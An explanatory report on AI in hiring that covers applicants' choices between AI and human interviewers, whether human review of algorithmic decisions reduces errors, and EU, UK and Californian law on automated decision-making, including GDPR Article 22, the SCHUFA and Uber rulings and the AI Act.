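Participants in conjoint experiments make hypothetical choices, but *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied people applying for real jobs. Between March and June 2025, a recruitment company in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI.

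In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The AI explained this at the start of its calls, so the 78% accepted it as an interviewer without agreeing to let it reject them.

The main drawback of choosing a human interviewer was the wait. The AI could interview applicants as soon as they received the invitation, and its interviews took place much sooner than recruiters' did. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience may be the main reason applicants chose the AI, but they did not test this experimentally. Convenience probably mattered less to applicants who came in person, since they were already at the recruitment centre. Of these applicants, 69% still chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied online.

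The way the company offered the choice may have affected both figures. Online applicants who didn't respond in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. Since they were already talking to the AI, some may have found it easiest to continue with it. At the centres, recruiters asked applicants to choose, and some applicants may have felt awkward about turning down the recruiter in front of them.

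Most applicants who thought AI would be bad for them at work still chose the AI interviewer (65%, compared with 77% of those who thought it would be good for them). These figures are rough because only 14% of the people invited completed the survey.

When applicants in the experiment had a choice, 22% took the human interviewer, while 5% of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to it. The true share of refusals may be higher, since others may have ignored the call or given up without saying why. Even so, most of the people who would have preferred a human seem to have gone ahead without one.

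Applicants interviewed by the AI were about as willing to recommend the company to a friend as those interviewed by a recruiter, and about as likely to accept a job offer (92% compared with 94%), but they found the conversation less natural. A larger share of all applicants received an offer after an AI interview (9.7% compared with 8.7%). In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. After the study, Jabarian became the company's unpaid chief AI economist.

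Applicants may also have chosen the interviewer they expected to do better with. Those who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the company's tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37 for those who chose the human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens when employers notice such differences. If employers ignore the choice, workers gain and employers hire more people, including some poor matches. If employers use the choice to judge applicants, stronger applicants gain and weaker ones lose, whether or not applicants realise they are being judged on it.

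This makes it harder to infer what people want from such choices. An employer could take a request for a human as a sign of confidence and a request for AI as a sign of weakness. Once applicants realised this, some who would rather talk to the AI would ask for a human.

### When AI scores the interview

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, came closer to testing how people react when AI judges them. In 2024 they advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. To continue, some applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and a small group had to attend a live Zoom interview. Most had to record answers to set questions, with no interviewer present. About half of those applicants read that AI would assess the recording, and the rest read that the hiring team would.

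The link kept 85% of applicants in the process and the live interview kept 68%, but only 40% completed the recorded interview. Completion was just 3 points lower among applicants who learned that AI would assess them. That difference could be chance, and the true effect could plausibly range from a drop of about 7 points to a very small rise. The live interview figure is uncertain by about 9 points either way because that group had only 94 people.

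These applicants could avoid AI only by dropping out and losing the chance of the job. In the 2022 American survey, 66% of adults said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. If even a third of that share of applicants had dropped out for this reason, completion would have fallen by far more than 3 points.

But the recorded interview may have hidden some of the objection to AI. It drove away more than half of the applicants, including many who thought a human would assess them. Many of the people who minded AI most might also have disliked recorded interviews, and so would have left whichever message they read. The applicants were also looking for technology jobs, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. And they were told who would assess the interview but not who would make the final choice, so they could still hope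 it would be a person.

The result helps explain why job seekers in Greenhouse's survey objected so much to AI scoring of pre-recorded videos. That objection combines complaints about the recorded format and the AI, and when Avery and colleagues separated the two, the format put off far more people.

The lack of a human to talk to can't be the only reason applicants disliked the recorded interview, since most applicants in the Philippines turned down a human interviewer. To find other reasons, Avery and colleagues asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine receiving an invitation to a live or a recorded interview. Those invited to the recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% among those invited to the live one. They also rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). An employer who spends no time on an interview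 can invite almost anyone, so people may value a human interviewer partly as a sign that they have a real chance.

### Letting an algorithm decide

In experiments where the algorithm makes the whole decision, the stakes are usually much lower than a job. *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) came close to real hiring. Participants in the role of workers did three tasks, then chose whether an algorithm or another participant in the role of a manager would make the hiring decision between them and another worker. They chose the algorithm more often when they knew that it did not use gender to predict how well they would do the job. The algorithm's appeal therefore depended partly on the information it used, which an employer can change without adding a human.

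Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, put participants in pairs and asked each one whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. Participants had earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, and every hundred tokens were worth between €1 and €6. The person was a stranger with nothing to gain, and the algorithm had learned from how people made similar decisions in an earlier study. More than 60% chose the algorithm.

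The human cost no more than the algorithm, so this result goes against even the weakest claim, that people prefer a human when all else is equal. Chugunova and Luhan had expected most people to choose the human unless they feared bias. In some versions, the stranger learned which painting each person had chosen, so he could favour someone who shared his taste. But people preferred the algorithm whether or not he could do this, so fear of bias doesn't seem to explain their choice.

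Participants were slightly more satisfied with the result, though, when the human had made the decision, whatever the decision was. They were least satisfied with decisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness. The human was also anonymous, didn't hear from the participants, and knew little about them beyond how they had earned their tokens, so he was not the kind of decision-maker people usually ask for, such as a manager who will listen to an applicant.

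Other real choices have gone against algorithms. The business students offered a free stress assessment, for example, were less likely to sign up when a computer would make the diagnosis. *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms* reports that MBA students and executives were also unlikely to recommend hiring algorithms, even though most of these potential users would have gained a lot in performance. They were half as likely to adopt an algorithm that reduced the number of women hired as one that didn't. They seem to have objected to who got the jobs, so adding a manager would not have satisfied them unless it changed the result.

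### Why do people say one thing and choose another?

Economists distinguish between what people say they want (stated preferences) and what they choose when the choice has consequences (revealed preferences). Much of the apparently large gap between the poll answers and the choices of job applicants in the Philippines may come from comparing different arrangements. Few people in polls accept an algorithm alone, but in the Philippines a person made the decision whichever interviewer the applicants chose.

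There is some evidence that applicants care about human involvement in hiring decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. If Jabarian and Henkel had let the AI make the hiring decision, more applicants might have chosen a human interviewer or withdrawn, but we can't tell from their experiment how many.

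Having a human behind the process can't explain the whole gap, however, because many Americans want AI to have no part in hiring, and an AI interview gives it one. The rest of the gap may be partly due to who was choosing. In the applicants' survey, 47% expected AI to affect them positively at work and 19% negatively, a more hopeful view than Americans tend to have. The experiment also did not include anyone who wouldn't consider a call centre job or who had stopped applying because of AI.

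The stakes are harder to judge. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month, more than the local minimum wage, so they mattered to applicants. A single interview mattered less, because it lasted 10 to 20 minutes, fewer than one in ten applications led to an offer, and applicants often applied to several recruitment companies at once. They had good reason to take the earliest interview. People might wait a week for a human if the decision were about parole or surgery, but none of these experiments gave them that choice.

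Some applicants may have chosen AI because they expected people to treat them unfairly. In the Philippines, 6.0% of surveyed applicants with a human interviewer said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 3.3% of those with the AI. This is weak evidence about why others chose AI, because few people in either group reported discrimination and they were describing an interview they had already had. Dargnies and colleagues provide better evidence, since workers in their study responded to whether the algorithm used gender. The experiment on dividing money suggests the opposite, but favouritism over a painting is a much milder threat than sexism in hiring.

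People can also want one thing as citizens and choose another as applicants. Poll respondents say what the rule should be for everyone, and they lose nothing by answering. An applicant who refuses an AI assessment loses her chance of the job without changing the employer's process. She may take the assessment and still want a law that gives everyone a human assessor. That could help explain why so few of the American applicants dropped out over AI scoring, but not why most of those in the Philippines turned down a human interviewer they could have had by asking.

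## Does a human reviewer make the decision better?

People who want a human to check an algorithm's decisions usually expect the reviewer to catch its mistakes. But reviewers also overturn correct decisions, so they reduce errors only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about job applicants and gets 100 of them wrong. A manager reviews every case and corrects 30% of the errors, which leaves 70. If he also overturns 2% of the 900 correct decisions, he adds 18 errors, for a total of 88. If he overturns 5% of them, he adds 45, for a total of 115, which is more than the software made alone.

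The same sum works for any reviewer. Let e be the share of decisions that the algorithm gets wrong, p the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and q the share of correct decisions that he overturns. The final error rate is:

e(1 − p) + (1 − e)q

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than (1 − e)/e times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, where e is the algorithm's error rate. If the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely. The manager who overturned 2% of the correct decisions was 15 times as likely, so review reduced errors. The one who overturned 5% was only six times as likely, so review increased them.

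The condition gets harder to meet as the algorithm improves. This table follows a reviewer who always corrects 30% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions:

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review | How many times likelier he must be to overturn a wrong decision than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 156 | More than 4 |
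| 10% | 100 | 88 | More than 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 54 | More than 19 |
| 2% | 20 | 34 | More than 49 |

The reviewer improves decisions in the first two rows and makes them worse in the last two, where there are fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. A real reviewer might do even worse with a better algorithm, since the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot.

The formula counts all errors equally, but some are often worse than others. If the manager reviews only rejections, every error he corrects is the rejection of a good applicant, and every error he adds is an interview for a weak one. In the example with 115 errors, he corrected 30 and added 45. His review would still be worthwhile if rejecting a good applicant were more than one and a half times as bad as interviewing a weak one.

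Employers also rarely know any of the three numbers, because they never find out how well the people they rejected would have done the job. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes the same problem in criminal courts, where researchers can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a jailed one would have.

### Can people tell when the algorithm is wrong?

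Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

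Whether adding a human reviewer improves on the algorithm alone depends on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (an effect size of 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (by 0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the benefit of human review depended heavily on the reviewer. The experiments used two tasks, neither of which involved judging people, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each. Participants who looked for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they did worse than the AI alone. Participants who identified birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

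This is a problem for human review in high-stakes selection, because the research that Meehl began suggests that a formula is often more accurate than a person there.

The pattern also seems to hold for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53). In the much smaller set of results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. But the results are close to those of the earlier analysis, which drew on almost entirely different studies.

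Many governments nevertheless rely on reviewers to make algorithms safe. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, and argues that they assume abilities people mostly lack. Agencies typically adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong. Green thinks noticing these errors is harder than making the prediction oneself. He cites experiments in which people rejected good advice and followed bad advice, and a study in which London police greatly overestimated how often a live facial recognition system was right.

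Green also argues that an algorithm can change how a diligent reviewer thinks. Judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to the risk of reoffending when they saw a risk score in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. A judge who sees a score may give less thought to whether the defendant will lose her job if he jails her, even if he doesn't approve the score automatically.

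Evidence from real courts suggests that judges don't defer to algorithms as much as people fear. In the first randomised field trial, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges followed a tool's recommendations about 70% of the time. But they made errors about as often when they saw the recommendations as when they didn't. Frequent overrides show that judges are using their own judgment, but they don't show that this judgment is better than the tool's.

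In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, also described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a minority seemed to make better decisions than the algorithm would have. They appeared to make good use of facts it didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges also looked beyond the algorithm's score, but they tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict how a defendant will behave.

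In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's score influences admissions officers at a selective American university. They had two models of similar accuracy, which gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.4 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

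No score led to automatic rejection, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider, so they were not simply approving a number. But only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed were admitted, and the true effect could plausibly be as large as one percentage point, about a quarter of that rate. The experiment also can't show whether the officers chose better than the models would have, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

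Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers intervene in the right cases. Lee and colleagues describe a study of child welfare workers who were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

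### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

Automation bias may be less general than studies of pilots and doctors suggest. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which other evidence contradicted the advice participants received. The 1,509 members of the public in the first two experiments and the 1,345 civil servants in the third were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. They may still have followed bad advice equally often from both.

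In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person they were assessing. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it applied as much to a human expert's advice as to an algorithm's. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show selective adherence, but they may have been unusually alert to discrimination because they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to make predictions.

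Selective adherence could make review look more effective than it is for some people. Suppose the software makes 50 errors about each of two groups, and the reviewer corrects 25 for one group but only 5 for the other. He corrects 30 of the 100 errors, as in the first example, but leaves 25 in one group and 45 in the other, a disparity that the software alone did not produce.

Reviewers can also make outcomes more equal. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers used their own judgment alongside a risk score to decide which reports to investigate. According to research that Lee and colleagues describe, the gap between Black and white children was 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. But when Kentucky gave judges bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode them in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.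 An agency can't assume that adding a human will make an algorithm's decisions either more or less fair.

### How review becomes a formality

The simplest cause of token review is workload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest but slowest form of human control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. If the insurer's manager has one free afternoon to review the 480 applicants the software rejected, he can spend about 30 seconds on each.

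People may also accept an algorithm's output because disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures they were led to believe AI had taken from company reports. Half had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but also changed fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was about the same as that of the other half.

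The extra work lowered both p and q in the formula. An employer might see the same effect if managers had to justify every override of the software but could agree with a click. This could reduce errors where reviewers do more harm than good, but it would also make the review less meaningful.

Targets can make human review worse. If the insurer judges its managers by how quickly they fill vacancies, the time they spend studying each application counts against them. A target for disagreement would instead reward overrides whether or not they were right. Green notes that some official guidance treats reviewers who agree with the algorithm too often as if they weren't there, which gives agencies a reason to want more overrides. A perfect reviewer of the original 1,000 decisions would overturn the 100 wrong ones and leave no errors. A reviewer who overturned 100 at random would also disagree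 with the software 10% of the time, but would correct about 10 errors and add about 90, leaving about 180.

Fear of blame also gives a manager a reason to follow the score. If he hires someone who does badly, he can blame the software if it recommended her, but he will be blamed himself if it rejected her. He is unlikely to find out that he turned down a good applicant, because she will be working somewhere else.

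Fear of blame may lead judges to override an algorithm too often as well as too rarely. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, everyone may hear about it, but nobody finds out that a defendant he jailed would have caused no trouble. This could help explain why judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release people, according to evidence cited by Green.

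### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer can also take the blame for a system he had little power to change, because he was the last person to handle the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose 2019 work Green cites, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the reviewer shields the organisation from blame.

Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the software, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't made the decision to use such an inaccurate system.

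Having a human in the loop may not give people someone to hold responsible. In the experiments on judges, human authority was enough to close the fairness gap even when the judge barely looked at the case. But a reviewer with formal authority may still lack the time to use it or any say over how the software works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a stricter test, called tracing, under which a person is responsible only if they understood the system's behaviour and could influence it.

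Green argues that requiring human oversight also lets agencies promote an algorithm's strengths while playing down its role when it is criticized. Austria's public employment service, for example, has praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but has answered criticism by calling it only a second opinion. If the public believes that a reviewer will catch mistakes, an agency may find it easier to adopt an algorithm that is not good enough.

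Green proposes instead moving the scrutiny from individual cases to the decision to use the algorithm. An agency would first have to show in writing that the algorithm is reliable and suits the task, and that people can oversee it effectively, preferably by running experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would have to publish this justification and get approval from the public or an elected body before using the algorithm. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how staff used it.

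Green recommends different amounts of human involvement for different decisions. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, humans should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most or all of the work, and too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. In other cases, humans should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

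Green's proposal would make leaders answer for choices that only they can make, but Green wrote it for government, and a private insurer has no elected council to approve its hiring software. A council could also approve an algorithm that decides alone, and an applicant might still resent that even if the algorithm was accurate and the vote was fair.

### What error rates leave out

Besides catching mistakes, a reviewer can listen to an applicant, tell her why he rejected her, and answer for the result. A company might reasonably keep a reviewer for these reasons even if he doesn't reduce errors.

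There is some evidence that people value fair procedures for more than their effect on errors. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment that varied the hiring system's error rate. The value people placed on safeguards such as an appeal hardly changed with the error rate. If they had wanted safeguards only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes.

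The result was less clear for human involvement, so people may still want a human partly to catch errors. Human involvement also mattered more to the job seekers than any other feature. They were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which AI made suggestions and a human decided than one in which AI decided alone, while an appeal added 16 points. British participants in the experiment on visas and parking permits cared more about appeals than about human involvement, but they were choosing how much of the decision to give an administrator, while the job seekers were choosing whether a human would make it.

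Listening can also make a reviewer more accurate. The manager has little to add if he reads only what the software has already processed, but if he phones an applicant, he may learn that she spent the two-year gap in her CV caring for her father. Such calls may let him correct errors that he could not have found in the file, though he may also be swayed by how confident an applicant sounds.

None of this justifies token review. A manager who clicks "approve" on 480 rejections doesn't listen to anyone, and he can't honestly explain decisions he never considered. The benefits of real review also don't cancel its errors. In the example where the manager leaves 115 errors instead of 100, 15 more people get the wrong result, and they may not be the ones who gained from being heard.

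### Which kinds of review work better?

Reviewers seem to do better when they contribute something different from the algorithm. A 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways that might explain this. An employer could let software score a skills test, have managers rate the interviews, and, as Meehl's work would suggest, combine the two scores with a formula.

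Another option is to make the reviewer reach a preliminary decision before he sees the algorithm's. Green cites experiments in which this improved the results, presumably because people couldn't start from the algorithm's answer. This option resembles the arrangement that Americans rated as fairest, in which an official always analysed the case as well as using an algorithm. The drawback of both is that the official does all the work he would have done without the software.

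Explanations of the algorithm's output are a less reliable remedy. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to a larger improvement over people working without AI, but that doesn't show that people given explanations did better than the AI would have alone.

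Training may help, although Green notes that it has not eliminated automation bias in past studies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to this bias than similar members of the public in a target identification exercise. The cadets' training could be the reason, but they may also have differed in other ways.

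Another option is to choose sceptical reviewers. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people who were wary of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while the chance of a bonus made no clear difference. But four of the seven figures used to measure accuracy were wrong, so doubting a figure was right more often than not. Sceptics also changed more of the correct figures. If an algorithm were wrong only 5% of the time, they could easily introduce more errors than they fixed.

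Employers can also choose which cases to review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a method that ranks hiring decisions by how biased they appear. A reviewer who checked the top 5% would see 55% of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6% if the cases were picked at random. The reviewer would still have to recognise and correct the bias.

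Choosing cases well can turn a harmful reviewer into a useful one. The manager who corrected 30% of errors and overturned 5% of correct decisions left 115 errors after reviewing all 1,000 cases. If a tool picked out 100 doubtful cases, half of them decided wrongly, and he reviewed only those, he would correct 15 errors and add two or three. That would leave about 88 errors, with a tenth as many cases to review. But the other 900 applicants would get their decision from the algorithm alone, which most people in the polls say they don't want.

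## When does the law require a human, and what counts as real involvement?

Employers in the European Union generally may not let software alone reject job applicants. UK employers may, as long as rejected applicants can ask for a person to review the decision. California allows it in many cases, but from July 2027 employers there will need a human to back up the software's advice before they discipline or fire anyone mainly because of it. The laws also differ on what that human has to do, and the EU is revising its law.

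### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main law on personal data since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies when the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer might avoid it by adding a person who does almost nothing. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in joint guidelines, which they revised in 2018. For human involvement to count under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the computer's output and have no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

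A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a state benefit. Rejecting a job applicant usually has no legal effect, because she had no right to the job. But the guidelines treat the loss of a job opportunity as similarly significant, along with decisions on credit, healthcare and university admission. The GDPR's preamble also gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

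Article 22 has three exceptions, reproduced in the DPO Centre's *Article 22*. A company may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

Employers can rarely rely on consent. Under the GDPR it must be freely given, and an applicant who would lose her chance of the job by refusing isn't free to refuse. Legal authorisation is mostly for governments that want, for instance, to detect tax fraud automatically. That leaves the contract exception. The guidelines give the example of a company that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need software to draw up a shortlist, because its staff couldn't realistically read them all. The insurer in our example could read its 500 applications in about a week, so it would have trouble showing that it needs software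 to reject 480 of them.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't say that human intervention has to be one of them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, says only that the safeguards "may include" human intervention.

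### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA maintained that the lenders made the decisions.

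The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, explains that two of the conditions in Article 22 were not in dispute, since SCHUFA produced its scores automatically and refusing credit affects people significantly. The question was whether a score could count as a decision. The CJEU relied on the German court's account that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that having a human at the bank made no difference if that person nearly always followed the score.

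The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If the law treated the bank as the only decision-maker, OQ would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA knew but would not have owed her an explanation. The CJEU went further in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, holding that people can ask which procedure and principles the company applied to their data to reach the result.

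Employers often buy their recruitment software, so the SCHUFA judgment could apply to hiring too. If the insurer rejected almost everyone who scored below 60 on a vendor's software, the vendor's score could itself count as the decision, even if a manager signed the rejections. But the CJEU didn't specify how often a company must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. A manager who interviewed a third of the low scorers would have a much better defence than the banks did.

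The judgment also settled an argument about what kind of right Article 22 provides. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the CJEU read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This matters in hiring because an applicant who receives a standard rejection email can't object to a decision by software if she doesn't know that software made it.

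### Uber's reviewers

The SCHUFA case was about the score, but in a 2023 case about Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the role of the humans. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

Uber had reviewers, but the court found that the company had not shown meaningful human intervention in the cases of three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

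The court therefore expected more of a reviewer than many members of the public do. In the experiments on sentencing and bail, a human judge with the final say made a decision seem as fair as one made without an algorithm, even if he hardly looked at the case. The Amsterdam court did not accept formal authority as enough. It also expected the company to provide the evidence, which is important because a driver cannot find out what a reviewer saw or how long the review took.

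In a related case, six drivers wanted to know how Uber's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. They relied on another part of the GDPR, which lets people obtain the data a company holds about them. The court ordered Uber to disclose some of this data and explain certain automated decisions, and did the same in a similar case against Ola, another ride-hailing company.

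### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On November 19, 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several of the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. The Commission wanted to change Article 22 in two ways. The first change would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which companies may make them. The second would have let companies use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

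Under the first change, the three conditions would be much the same as the present exceptions. But EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the CJEU's interpretation in SCHUFA depended on there being a prohibition.

The member states seem to have dropped this change early. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The second change survived at least until the summer. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June 22, describes Article 22 as a right again, but its explanatory notes say that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent the controller" from using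 automation alone. Under the draft, the company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective methods, but this applies only to a choice between automated methods.

At present, an applicant can argue that the insurer didn't need software because a manager could have read 500 applications in a week. This is one of the best arguments against the insurer, but under the amendment it would no longer be enough on its own to show that the automated decision was unnecessary. The insurer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract, and applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

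*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a study by researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, who asked how the Uber cases would have turned out under the proposal. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automatic fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. The drivers might also have struggled to obtain the evidence, because the Commission wanted to let companies resist requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. The June draft has a narrower test, which would require a company to show that the person making the request had an abusive intention.

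None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on October 21. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported in late October that Parliament still had none. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. Until the two sides agree, the present Article 22 applies.

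### How the AI Act differs

The GDPR focuses on whether a human took part in a decision about a particular person, while the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, focuses on whether people can keep a system under control. The Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, whether or not a manager makes the final decision.

Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

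Neither article generally requires anyone to look at each case. An employee who checked every week whether the software was rejecting an unusual number of older applicants could be providing oversight, even if he never opened an application. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

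Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must explain what part it played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision, so the organization can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer, as it can with Article 22. But Article 86 doesn't give people a right to have someone reconsider the decision.

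The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk hiring systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. Unlike the changes to Article 22, this delay is already law. The Council adopted it on June 29, 2026, as part of a separate AI package, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage*, an interview with an EDRi policy adviser, confirms both new dates.

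### The UK allows automated decisions by default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK version. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and took effect in February 2026.

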